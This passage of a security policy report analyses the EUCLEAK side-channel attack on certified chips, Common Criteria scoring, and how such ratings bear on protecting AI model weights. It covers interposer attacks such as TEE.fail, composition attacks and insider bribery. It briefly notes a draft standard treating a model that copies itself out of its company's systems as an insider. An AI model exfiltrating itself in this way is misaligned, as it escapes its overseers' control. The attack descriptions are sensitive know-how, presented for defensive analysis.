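Roche worked on the attack for two years, with long pauses, and at one point abandoned the project. The measuring equipment cost about €10,000, including a computer. For the YubiKey, Roche used a better oscilloscope, which added about €30,000 to the cost, but was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough.

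Stealing a key with the finished method takes much less effort. The attacker opens the device's plastic case and measures its emissions for a few minutes. The calculation then took about 24 hours, and Roche expected better software to reduce this to less than an hour. The attacker has to repeat the measurement for each key, and must also close the case again to keep the owner from noticing. Some websites also ask for a password, which the attacker would need to steal separately.

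The flawed code was in use for more than 14 years and went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at AVA_VAN.4 for trusted platform modules and AVA_VAN.5 for the other chips. Roche suspects that every Infineon security chip with this library is vulnerable. The full attack worked on two products, and two more showed strong evidence of the same weakness. Many cards with Infineon chips are not affected, because large card manufacturers often write their own libraries. Roche did not test any passports, although some passport software uses Infineon's library.

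The evaluators had a partial excuse, because Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this form of Euclid's algorithm, and a 2020 paper had described it as safe because nobody had published an attack. But cryptographers had known since 2001 that a few bits of *k* from each of several signatures can be enough to recover the key, so an operation on *k* whose duration varies is a warning sign. Roche noticed the variation without the source code, which evaluators at these grades could read.

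Laboratories also have only about three person-months to test a new chip against all types of attack, so no single evaluation could have matched the time spent on Roche's project. Eighty evaluations together would have taken years of work, but they apparently did not amount to one long investigation, perhaps because each started from the same catalogue of known attacks and relied on earlier results.

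### What EUCLEAK would score

Scoring the attack with the smartcard table shows whether the chips would have kept their grade if an evaluator had found it. Several of Roche's figures can be scored in more than one way, so the table below gives low, middle and high estimates. The attack needed only public information and fewer than ten samples, so both factors score 0 in all three estimates.

| Phase and factor | Low | Middle | High |
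|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | One to four months: 5 | Over four months: 6 | Over four months: 6 |
| Identification: expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 5 | Multiple experts: 7 |
| Identification: equipment | Standard: 1 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 3 |
| Identification: practice device | Public: 0 | Restricted: 2 | Restricted: 2 |
| Exploitation: time | Under one day: 3 | Under one day: 3 | Under one week: 4 |
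| Exploitation: expertise | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 4 |
| Exploitation: equipment | Standard: 2 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **18** | **25** | **30** |

The assumptions behind these values are as follows:

- **Time for identification.** Roche gives dates but no working hours. The low estimate assumes that the pauses took up most of the two years.
- **Expertise.** One person did most of the work, but it involved reverse engineering, cryptography and side-channel analysis. An evaluator could count these as separate fields.
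- **Equipment.** At about €10,000, the cheaper set-up might count as standard. However, ENISA's list of examples classes a station for electromagnetic measurements as specialised.
- **Practice device.** Roche first studied a smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, the Feitian A22, because it accepts keys that the user chooses. Anyone could buy one. If outsiders did not know that it could stand in for the YubiKey, ENISA's rule on sibling products gives 2 points.
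- **Exploitation.** The attacker follows Roche's finished method. The high estimate assumes that this still takes an expert and slightly more than a day.

All three totals are below 31, so a chip with this weakness fails AVA_VAN.5. With the low estimate, it would meet only AVA_VAN.2.

Rating Roche's analysis software as bespoke equipment would add 2 points to the high estimate, bringing it to 32, above the pass mark. But ENISA treats this rating as an alternative to counting the time and expertise that went into the software, so keeping the high values for those factors would count some of the work twice.

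The conclusion is less clear for the trusted platform modules. They were certified at AVA_VAN.4, which requires 25 points, the same as the middle estimate. Also, Roche found only signs of the weakness in these chips and did not extract a key from any of them.

The general table could give the opposite result for AVA_VAN.5. If the attack took more than six months of work to develop, it would score 19 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The total of 29 is above the general pass mark of 25, so a product with the same flaw could keep its AVA_VAN.5 certificate.

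Once the attack counts as mature, the middle estimate will lose its 11 identification points for time and expertise and fall to 14, which is too low for any grade. Other laboratories are already interested in the attack. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the security company NCC Group was asked in late 2024 to reproduce EUCLEAK.

### How developers and certification bodies responded

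Roche informed Infineon, Yubico, Feitian and the German and French authorities in April 2024. Yubico confirmed within a week that its whole YubiKey 5 series was vulnerable. It was already replacing Infineon's library with its own, and devices with the new firmware appeared in May. Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* reports that Yubico's advisory also covered other products, including the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM. Yubico emphasised that an attacker needs physical access, specialised equipment and detailed knowledge of the targeted account.

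Feitian replied that it had updated the smartcard years earlier and that its current products used its own library. Roche's measurements of one other Feitian device were consistent with this. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that all its chips were affected. By late July it had a working correction that used a larger random number. It offered Roche a corrected chip to test, but Roche declined because evaluators with access to the source code could check the correction better. The German and French authorities each met Roche to discuss the technical details.

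The correction did not help most existing owners, because YubiKey firmware cannot be updated, and neither can the library in most other products with these chips. When Roche published the attack in September 2024, the corrected library had apparently not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Roche still advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, since the devices protect against phishing, which is far more common than attacks that require a stolen device and an electromagnetic probe.

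Some certification bodies limit how old the evidence behind a new certificate can be. According to *Chain of trust* (2024), the German and Dutch schemes require re-evaluation of the oldest certificate in a composite product every 18 months. Re-evaluation lets a laboratory apply newly published attacks. However, the frequent re-evaluations of Infineon's chips did not reveal EUCLEAK because nobody had published the attack yet.

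Buyers often cannot tell how a developer has dealt with a known flaw. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 maintenance updates for products with known vulnerabilities. These updates let a developer make minor changes without a full re-evaluation. One left a vulnerable feature in the product and revised the guidance to keep the feature switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were public before the product was certified. According to several updates, flaws were outside the target of evaluation, but the reasons were in a confidential report.

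### How many certified products have known vulnerabilities

These cases cannot show how often certified products fail, because researchers choose prominent targets and usually publish only their successes. Janovsky and colleagues therefore compared all Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of flaws.

They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates (5.4%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (7.4%). These figures are probably too low, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. Of those 684, 362 (53%) had vulnerabilities, but that share is probably too high for certified products in general, since products often enter the database because someone has reported a flaw in them.

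The counts also contain errors in both directions. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 89% of the matches were correct. The method counts flaws in parts of a product outside the target of evaluation. Those flaws affect the buyer too, though a developer might object to counting them.

About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The most common types were ordinary programming errors, such as writing beyond the end of a block of memory, and the pattern resembled that of open-source software. The other 41% were public before certification. Some of the affected products may already have contained a fix, but this is often unclear from the published documents.

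In these data, the researchers found only two vulnerabilities in certified smartcards: ROCA, linked to 16 certificates, and a side-channel flaw described in *A Side Journey to Titan* (Roche et al., 2021), linked to 7. The smartcard industry does not mainly report flaws through the public database, so this low number is not evidence that smartcards are secure. The researchers left smartcards out of the rest of their analysis.

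An early end to a certificate is not a reliable sign of a vulnerability either. Of 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, only two covered products with a known vulnerability. The researchers conclude that most of these certificates ended early for other reasons, which certification bodies do not publish.

### Whether products with higher grades do better

The same study tested whether products certified to stricter requirements have fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, measuring severity by average CVSS score. It used a rank correlation, which is −1 if products with higher grades always do better, 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if they always do worse.

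| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with severity |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| EAL | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Configuration management (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Handling of reported flaws (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 (no benefit found) | 0.14 (no benefit found) |

Products with higher AVA_VAN grades had almost as many known vulnerabilities as others, but the vulnerabilities were less severe on average. This is the best statistical evidence that the grades are useful. It also supports judging a product by its AVA_VAN grade instead of its EAL, though the difference between the two is small. ALC_FLR showed no benefit.

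The correlations do not prove that attack testing caused the difference. Configuration management, which covers how developers track versions and changes, correlates with severity as strongly as vulnerability analysis does. Careful developers may do well on both. Product type could also explain part of the result, since simple devices are easier to certify at high grades and have less code that could contain mistakes.

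The study also provides little evidence about AVA_VAN.5. Its analysis left out smartcards, which according to *Chain of trust* make up 72% of active certificates at EAL4 or above.

For the highest grades, the published attacks provide better evidence. The payment terminals, which never had a proper Common Criteria certificate, were defeated with a paperclip within minutes. The 2021 attack on Google's Titan security key, which contained a certified NXP chip, took about ten hours with the device and six hours of calculation. EUCLEAK took an expert two years to develop, but it is quick to repeat. In both attacks on security keys, the researchers first had to find a similar smartcard to practise on.

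Roche first looked for a weakness in the main calculation of the signature, a well-known target for side-channel attacks, and found none. Infineon's protection failed instead in the division steps, which had received less attention.

ROCA and Minerva do not fit this pattern, because neither attack required defeating a chip's physical defences. The published cases therefore suggest that a high AVA_VAN grade is mainly evidence of resistance to known physical attacks, and much weaker evidence that the mathematics is sound or that a developer has combined certified parts correctly.

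## What the ratings imply for AI model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's restrictions. A company can encrypt the weights and keep the encryption keys in an HSM with a high FIPS 140 level or AVA_VAN grade. The HSM's rating describes how well it protects the keys, but the weights are outside the HSM for most of the time they are in use.

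### How weights differ from a key

A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, and an employee could copy it onto a slip of paper. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts on how to protect weights and reported that some leading models were already a terabyte or larger (RAND, 2024). A terabyte is about 30 billion times the size of the key.

Weights are easier to protect than keys in one respect. Because weights are large, a company can make them slow to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold them. RAND gives the example of limiting a server's output to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to leave, while a key would take a third of a second.

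The real margin is smaller. A thief could copy a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, which still performs decently, and for some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which reduces the 285 years to about 28.

The limit also has to cover all users combined. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with at most, for example, 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need more than eight years to take out an effective 100 gigabytes, but one who controlled all 50 would need two months. Some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

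In other respects, weights are harder to protect than keys. An HSM can use a key without releasing it, but no HSM can run a large AI model. Large models run on accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations, and accelerators need the weights in readable form while they compute. Each large model is spread over several accelerators, and a company with many customers runs many copies at once.

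Many people and systems also work with the weights. Companies use them for training, research, internal services and public services, and sometimes install them on another organisation's premises. Even under RAND's fairly strict rules, up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. Some of the experts insisted that access must be cut to the low tens of people, while others considered this unnecessary or infeasible.

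Finally, a company cannot undo the theft of its weights, whereas a certificate authority can revoke and replace a stolen key, and a bank can block a stolen card. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) in 2024, when training a leading model cost $78 million or more. The thief's copy keeps all its abilities, though better models may later make it less valuable.

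### The argument from the module's rating

Someone responsible for weights might reason that they are safe because their keys are in a highly rated module. This argument has four premises:

1. The company encrypts the weights wherever they leave protected hardware.
2. The keys never leave the module.
3. An attacker has to defeat the module, and cannot misuse an authorised system or person instead.
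4. The module's rating covers the attackers who would try.

The conclusion needs all four, because an attacker can use whichever one is false.

### Weights in memory

Encrypting weights on disks and networks is routine, but protecting them while an accelerator uses them is harder because an administrator or intruder who controls an ordinary server can read its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor creates an isolated environment and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. It also signs a statement, called an attestation, describing the code running in the environment. The company checks the attestation and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights.

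This protection has a gap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states. It notes that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

In 2025 researchers published three such attacks on the main processors. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker places between the processor and its memory.

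| Attack | Discoverers | Memory type | Cost of the hardware | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | DDR4 | Under €50 | Manipulates signals to reach protected memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Observes encrypted data and infers its content |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The same approach on newer processors |

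Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a single range for the first two attacks together, and the figure for WireTap is the top of that range. According to KU Leuven, Battering RAM leaves no trace, and data centre maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry it out. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

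WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a shortcut in the encryption, by which the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory location in the same way. An observer cannot read the data directly but can recognise repetitions and gradually build a dictionary that links encrypted values to known ones. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used this to recover the key with which an Intel processor signs its attestations. As in EUCLEAK, the key leaked through a secret number used to produce a signature.

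An earlier Intel design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel changed the encryption to raise the limit to one terabyte. That change introduced the weakness, but it also made the technology practical for the weights of large models, which need that much memory.

With the stolen key, the researchers could forge attestations for a computer that had no protection. They could also present the attestation of an Nvidia accelerator in another computer as if it came from their own machine. A company that relied on these checks would send the decryption key for its weights to a machine whose operator could read everything.

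SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for the attacks. In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same position, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Intel told the researchers that an update could not change the encryption in existing processors.

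The vendors' position is defensible for a server in a well-guarded building, where an attacker would first have to get past the guards or recruit an employee. It is much weaker when the weights run on a customer's premises or in a data centre whose operator the company does not trust. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of confidential computing have begun to compensate for the protection the chip lacks by checking where a server is located, or by accepting only particular processors known to be in secure places.

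Attackers may not need the keys to steal model weights. Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft, which extracted weights by exploiting patterns in encrypted data.

### What a certificate for AI hardware would cover

A certificate for an accelerator or processor would support the first premise only if it covered the parts where the weights are readable. The FIPS 140 boundary might enclose only a small security processor that stores the chip's identity key. The compute cores and main memory would then be outside the validation, whatever its level. A certificate for one generation of a chip also does not cover the next.

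Thiergart and colleagues compare current accelerators with what they consider necessary and mention no FIPS 140 or Common Criteria certificate for any of them. They do not require one in their draft either. They tell buyers to run their own tests on a sample of the chips, checking that the main processor cannot read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These are functional tests, which resemble FIPS 140 testing more than an open-ended search for attacks.

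A Common Criteria certificate could be misleading if it were based on the vendors' threat model. The security target would include the assumption that the server stands in a guarded building, so the evaluators could disregard TEE.fail. The processor could then earn AVA_VAN.5 despite being vulnerable to an attack that costs less than $1,000.

If the evaluators counted the attack, it would probably get a low score. Suppose several experts spent more than four months developing it with public information and a few samples. In the smartcard table, identification would score 6 for time, 7 for expertise and 1 for standard equipment. If a proficient person could then repeat the attack within a day, exploitation would add 3 for time, 2 for expertise and 2 for equipment. The total of 21 is enough for AVA_VAN.3 but four points short of AVA_VAN.4. The researchers do not say how long their work took,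 and a shorter project would score less.

The price of the equipment contributed to this result. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for observing memory traffic at about $170,000, and ENISA would class equipment at that price as specialised. Cheap second-hand parts count as standard equipment, which lowers the score by 2 points in each phase.

### Keys outside the module

An HSM can hold a key securely but is poorly suited to decrypting terabytes of weights every time a server starts. Companies usually protect large files with two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key in the HSM encrypts the data key. When a server needs the file, the HSM decrypts the data key, and the server receives the decrypted key.

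In this arrangement, the statement that "the keys never leave the module" is true only of the master key. The HSM sends the data key to a server that its rating does not cover, and an attacker needs only that key to read the weights. If the server used a forged attestation to get the data key, the HSM would still have worked exactly as its certificate describes.

Encryption also changes which defences matter. A limit on network output makes it very slow to steal a terabyte of weights, but an attacker who has stolen a backup disk with the encrypted weights needs only the 32-byte key. The company therefore has to protect the encrypted copies as well as the key, although many people would regard a lost encrypted disk as harmless.

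For stronger protection, RAND recommends that the environment running the model generate the key itself, never release it, and run only code that the company has reviewed and signed in advance. That code could return the model's answers but not the weights or the key. Against the strongest attackers, RAND also rules out any way to recover a lost key. This removes a route that an insider might use, but it also means that the owner can't decrypt the copy if the key is lost.

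An HSM's rating has little bearing on such a system, because the key is in the same hardware as the weights. The security of the weights depends on how well that hardware resists attack, and RAND noted that confidential computing for AI chips did not yet include protection against physical attacks.

### Authorised systems and people

The attack on the IBM 4758 showed that permitted commands can defeat a module whose physical protection is intact. Systems that hold weights have the same problem on a larger scale. RAND describes a program that returns a single weight from a position the user chooses. One request reveals almost nothing, but a user who repeats it for every position gets the whole model.

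Thiergart and colleagues call such combinations of individually permitted operations "composition attacks" and say that current accelerators lack mechanisms to prevent them. The accelerator's firmware could prevent them by accepting operations only in an approved order. Alternatively, the company could merge many operations into larger blocks and verify that these blocks cannot leak data, alone or together. This would not require the chip maker's cooperation, but it may complicate the company's software.

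An attacker can also enter through ordinary office software. Suppose intruders exploit a flaw in a supplier's program and reach an AI company's business systems, which contain salary records and internal messages but no weights. The weights are still protected, but the intruders could use the records and messages to decide whom to impersonate or bribe. No HSM rating would have helped anyone predict how long the break-in took, because the intruders didn't attack any cryptographic hardware.

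RAND's experts considered people a weak point. They estimated the chance that one attacker would succeed against an arbitrary organisation with each of several methods:

| Method | Cybercrime syndicates and similar attackers | Standard operations by leading states | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or persuading someone to cooperate | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
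| Extortion | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting the attacker's own candidate hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

These figures are rough averages of opinions. Bribing one employee does not necessarily give access to the weights, but a successful bribe can let an attacker bypass the HSM. Dual control, which certificate authorities use for their signing keys, helps only if it covers every route to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people for critical operations on weights, including one from the most thoroughly vetted group. They doubt whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

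The model itself may have authorised access. The draft standard treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as a type of insider. An HSM cannot distinguish a valid request from a researcher's program from one sent by a model misusing that program's permissions.

### Attackers beyond the rating

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system should withstand. SL3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, SL4 covers most standard operations by leading state agencies, and SL5 covers most top-priority operations by the most capable agencies. These levels do not correspond to the similarly numbered FIPS 140 levels, which grade protections.

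Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 attacker as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The Common Criteria tables barely distinguish this attacker from a much smaller one. In the smartcard table, points for time stop rising after four months, and "multiple experts" is the highest level of expertise. A few specialists who work for five months with two types of bespoke equipment therefore get the same points for time, expertise and equipment as the SL5 attacker.

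ENISA's master-key rule, which gives no exploitation points when one success reveals a secret shared by every copy of a product, shows how a one-off theft might score. Suppose a well-funded team extracts the weights in a project of two months:

| Factor | Level | Identification points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over one month | 5 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts | 7 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical | 6 |
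| Equipment | Multiple bespoke | 7 |
| Exploitation | Not needed | 0 |
| **Total** | | **25** |

A score of 25 is only in the moderate band, even though the team needed closely held design documents and at least two types of machine that each cost more than €200,000. A product vulnerable to this attack would fail AVA_VAN.5 but could still be certified at AVA_VAN.4. For a company whose most valuable asset is a single set of weights, AVA_VAN.4 would be weak assurance against a state attacker.

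This calculation is an illustration, not a rating, because evaluators score a particular attack on a defined product and this example has neither. The smartcard table was also made for small devices that attackers can take home, so it has no points for getting into a guarded data centre. An HSM would be rated under the table for devices with security boxes, where the same work would score about 22 for identification if the team practised on one functional sample. That table's rules do not include the master-key rule.

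The rule fits weights imperfectly. A team that buys an accelerator and learns to break it has a method but no weights, because its own copy contains none. It still has to use the method once on a machine that holds them. If that took experts up to a day with one type of bespoke equipment, exploitation would add 3 points for time, 4 for expertise and 6 for equipment. The total would rise to 38, above the 31 required for AVA_VAN.5. Whether the product passes AVA_VAN.5 therefore depends on how the points are counted, even though the company would lose its weights either way.

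Even a rating of 31 points would not rule out a successful attack by a capable state. A product can pass AVA_VAN.5 despite known attacks that score above the pass mark, and AI tools may reduce the effort those attacks take.

### What security plans for AI ask of the two schemes

RAND's most ambitious proposal is a new type of HSM for AI that would keep both the weights and their keys inside the device. It would answer queries and allow limited further training, but its hardware would block any output of the weights. The device would also limit the choice of training settings, because users might otherwise extract the weights from the results of many training runs.

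RAND drew this idea from the protection of root certificate keys, which must also stay secret while serving many users. It considered the approach far more robust than the other measures in its study, because no one could access the weights except through a few fixed functions. Someone could still misuse those functions, for example by training a similar model on the device's answers.

RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and several design questions were open. Accelerators exchange large amounts of data during training, which means that many HSMs would have to work together quickly without exposing data on the connections between them. A company would also need a safe way to copy weights to more devices when demand rises.

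RAND requires the casing to meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but the standard has only four levels, so no laboratory could test against this requirement. RAND may have meant Level 4, but that would still leave side-channel attacks untested. RAND also says that meeting the standard may not be enough and recommends advice from national security agencies.

Thiergart and colleagues use FIPS 140 for a narrower task, requiring Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between separate facilities. Each connection must have two of these devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in one product still has to break the other. The draft leaves open whether Level 3 is adequate against SL5 attackers, or whether companies need encryptors certified by the US National Security Agency, which are normally available only to the government and its contractors. It also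 leaves open whether any long-distance connection can be safe from such attackers.

For the weights, the draft relies mainly on other measures. The servers that hold them form an isolated part of a network with no outside connections, and hardware limits how much data can leave. To move more than the limit allows, staff have to carry encrypted disks. The servers stand in racks that reduce electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. FIPS 140 laboratories do not test for this kind of leakage.

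Under the draft, accelerators would also need tamper protection that covers the compute cores and memory as well as the small part that stores keys. This protection may erase sensitive data when it detects an attack. Data would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt it. The accelerator would also decide whether the main processor may read its memory, which would remove the dependence that TEE.fail exploited. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that keeps the main processor out of the trusted part of the system. Chip makers have to include such features before they finalise a design, so a company that wants them has to ask before then.

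Another approach is to protect the whole building and rely less on the security of each chip. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes dividing a data centre into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Mathematical proofs would establish that critical components behave as specified. RAND says such centres can be built today with proven technology, but they would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so they are not a substitute for ordinary commercial data centres.

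Several organisations want a common standard for AI data centres. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes starting with current best practice and adding stricter levels later, up to protection against sophisticated states. Governments could refer to these levels in purchasing and export rules. The paper also recommends public funding to harden AI chips against side-channel attacks. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach SL5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) analyses the gaps in existing standards and argues that the concentration of value in these centres creates an unusual threat.

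NIST has also begun work in this area. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that NIST published a first draft of Special Publication 800-239 in the summer of 2026, with an analysis of threats and gaps and a set of basic recommendations. Unlike FIPS 140, which is a scheme for testing products, a publication of this kind gives guidance for a whole facility.

### Whether weights need their own protection profile

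A Common Criteria protection profile for hardware that holds weights would state whether the hardware has to resist someone who opens the server, whether the main processor is trusted, and which parts of the accelerator the evaluation must cover. Two accelerators certified against the same profile would then be comparable. Vendors now answer these questions differently, so a company that compares "confidential computing" features may be comparing products with quite different assumptions.

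A profile would also give chip makers a clear target early enough to design for it. One AI company may have little influence over a chip maker's plans, but a requirement shared by many buyers or written into government purchasing rules would be harder to ignore. Laboratories could build a catalogue of attacks on AI hardware, as they have for smartcards, and would have to consider interposers on every new chip.

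Independent review is another advantage. Under the draft SL5 standard, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager can approve its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A laboratory paid by the developer also has a conflict of interest, but a certification body at least reviews the laboratory's work.

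O'Donoghue's objection that the smartcard method assumes shared secrets applies less to model weights than to phones. AI accelerators may have individual keys, but every machine that runs a model holds the same weights, so the method is right to assume that one successful attack can be catastrophic.

The first argument against a profile is that the target of evaluation is hard to define. An accelerator is a product with clear limits, but the system that holds weights includes servers, networks, software, a building and hundreds of people. Common Criteria was made for products, and the ISO/IEC working group responsible for it is still studying how well the concept fits AI. If a profile covered only the accelerator, a buyer might assume that the certificate covered the whole system, which is the same error as in the argument from the HSM's rating.

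Another problem is that a certificate covers one version of a product, while AI companies constantly change their software and often move to new chips. A company might have to choose between a certified accelerator and a faster one that no laboratory has finished evaluating, and it would be under strong pressure to choose the faster one.

Certification under EUCC could also conflict with secrecy, because ENISA publishes the security target of every certified product. RAND recommends that companies facing state attackers treat significant details of their weight protection as sensitive. A chip maker can probably publish a general description of its product without much harm, but an AI company would have good reason not to publish a description of its data centre.

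RAND warns that prescriptive rules can direct an organisation's attention towards a fixed list and away from its particular needs, and says that its own benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Even the highest AVA_VAN grade also assumes attackers much weaker than those that worry AI companies most, so a profile could make a system look ready for SL5 when it had not been tested against attacks of that strength.

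These objections apply mainly to a profile for a complete data centre. The case is better for a narrow profile that covers the accelerator and any processor it must trust, with physical attacks in scope. Under such a profile, vendors could not have excluded attacks like TEE.fail when certifying their hardware. It would leave staff, buildings and networks to other standards.

Such a profile would need its own pass marks. A single total is unsuitable because an attack that is hard to discover can score highly even if it is easy to repeat. Once researchers have published a method, a thief needs to repeat it only once to take the weights. In the estimate for TEE.fail above, that repetition scored only 7 points. The rules for payment terminals already set a separate minimum for exploitation, and a profile for AI hardware could do the same. It would also need a high minimum for identification alone,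 because the first successful attack may already yield the weights.
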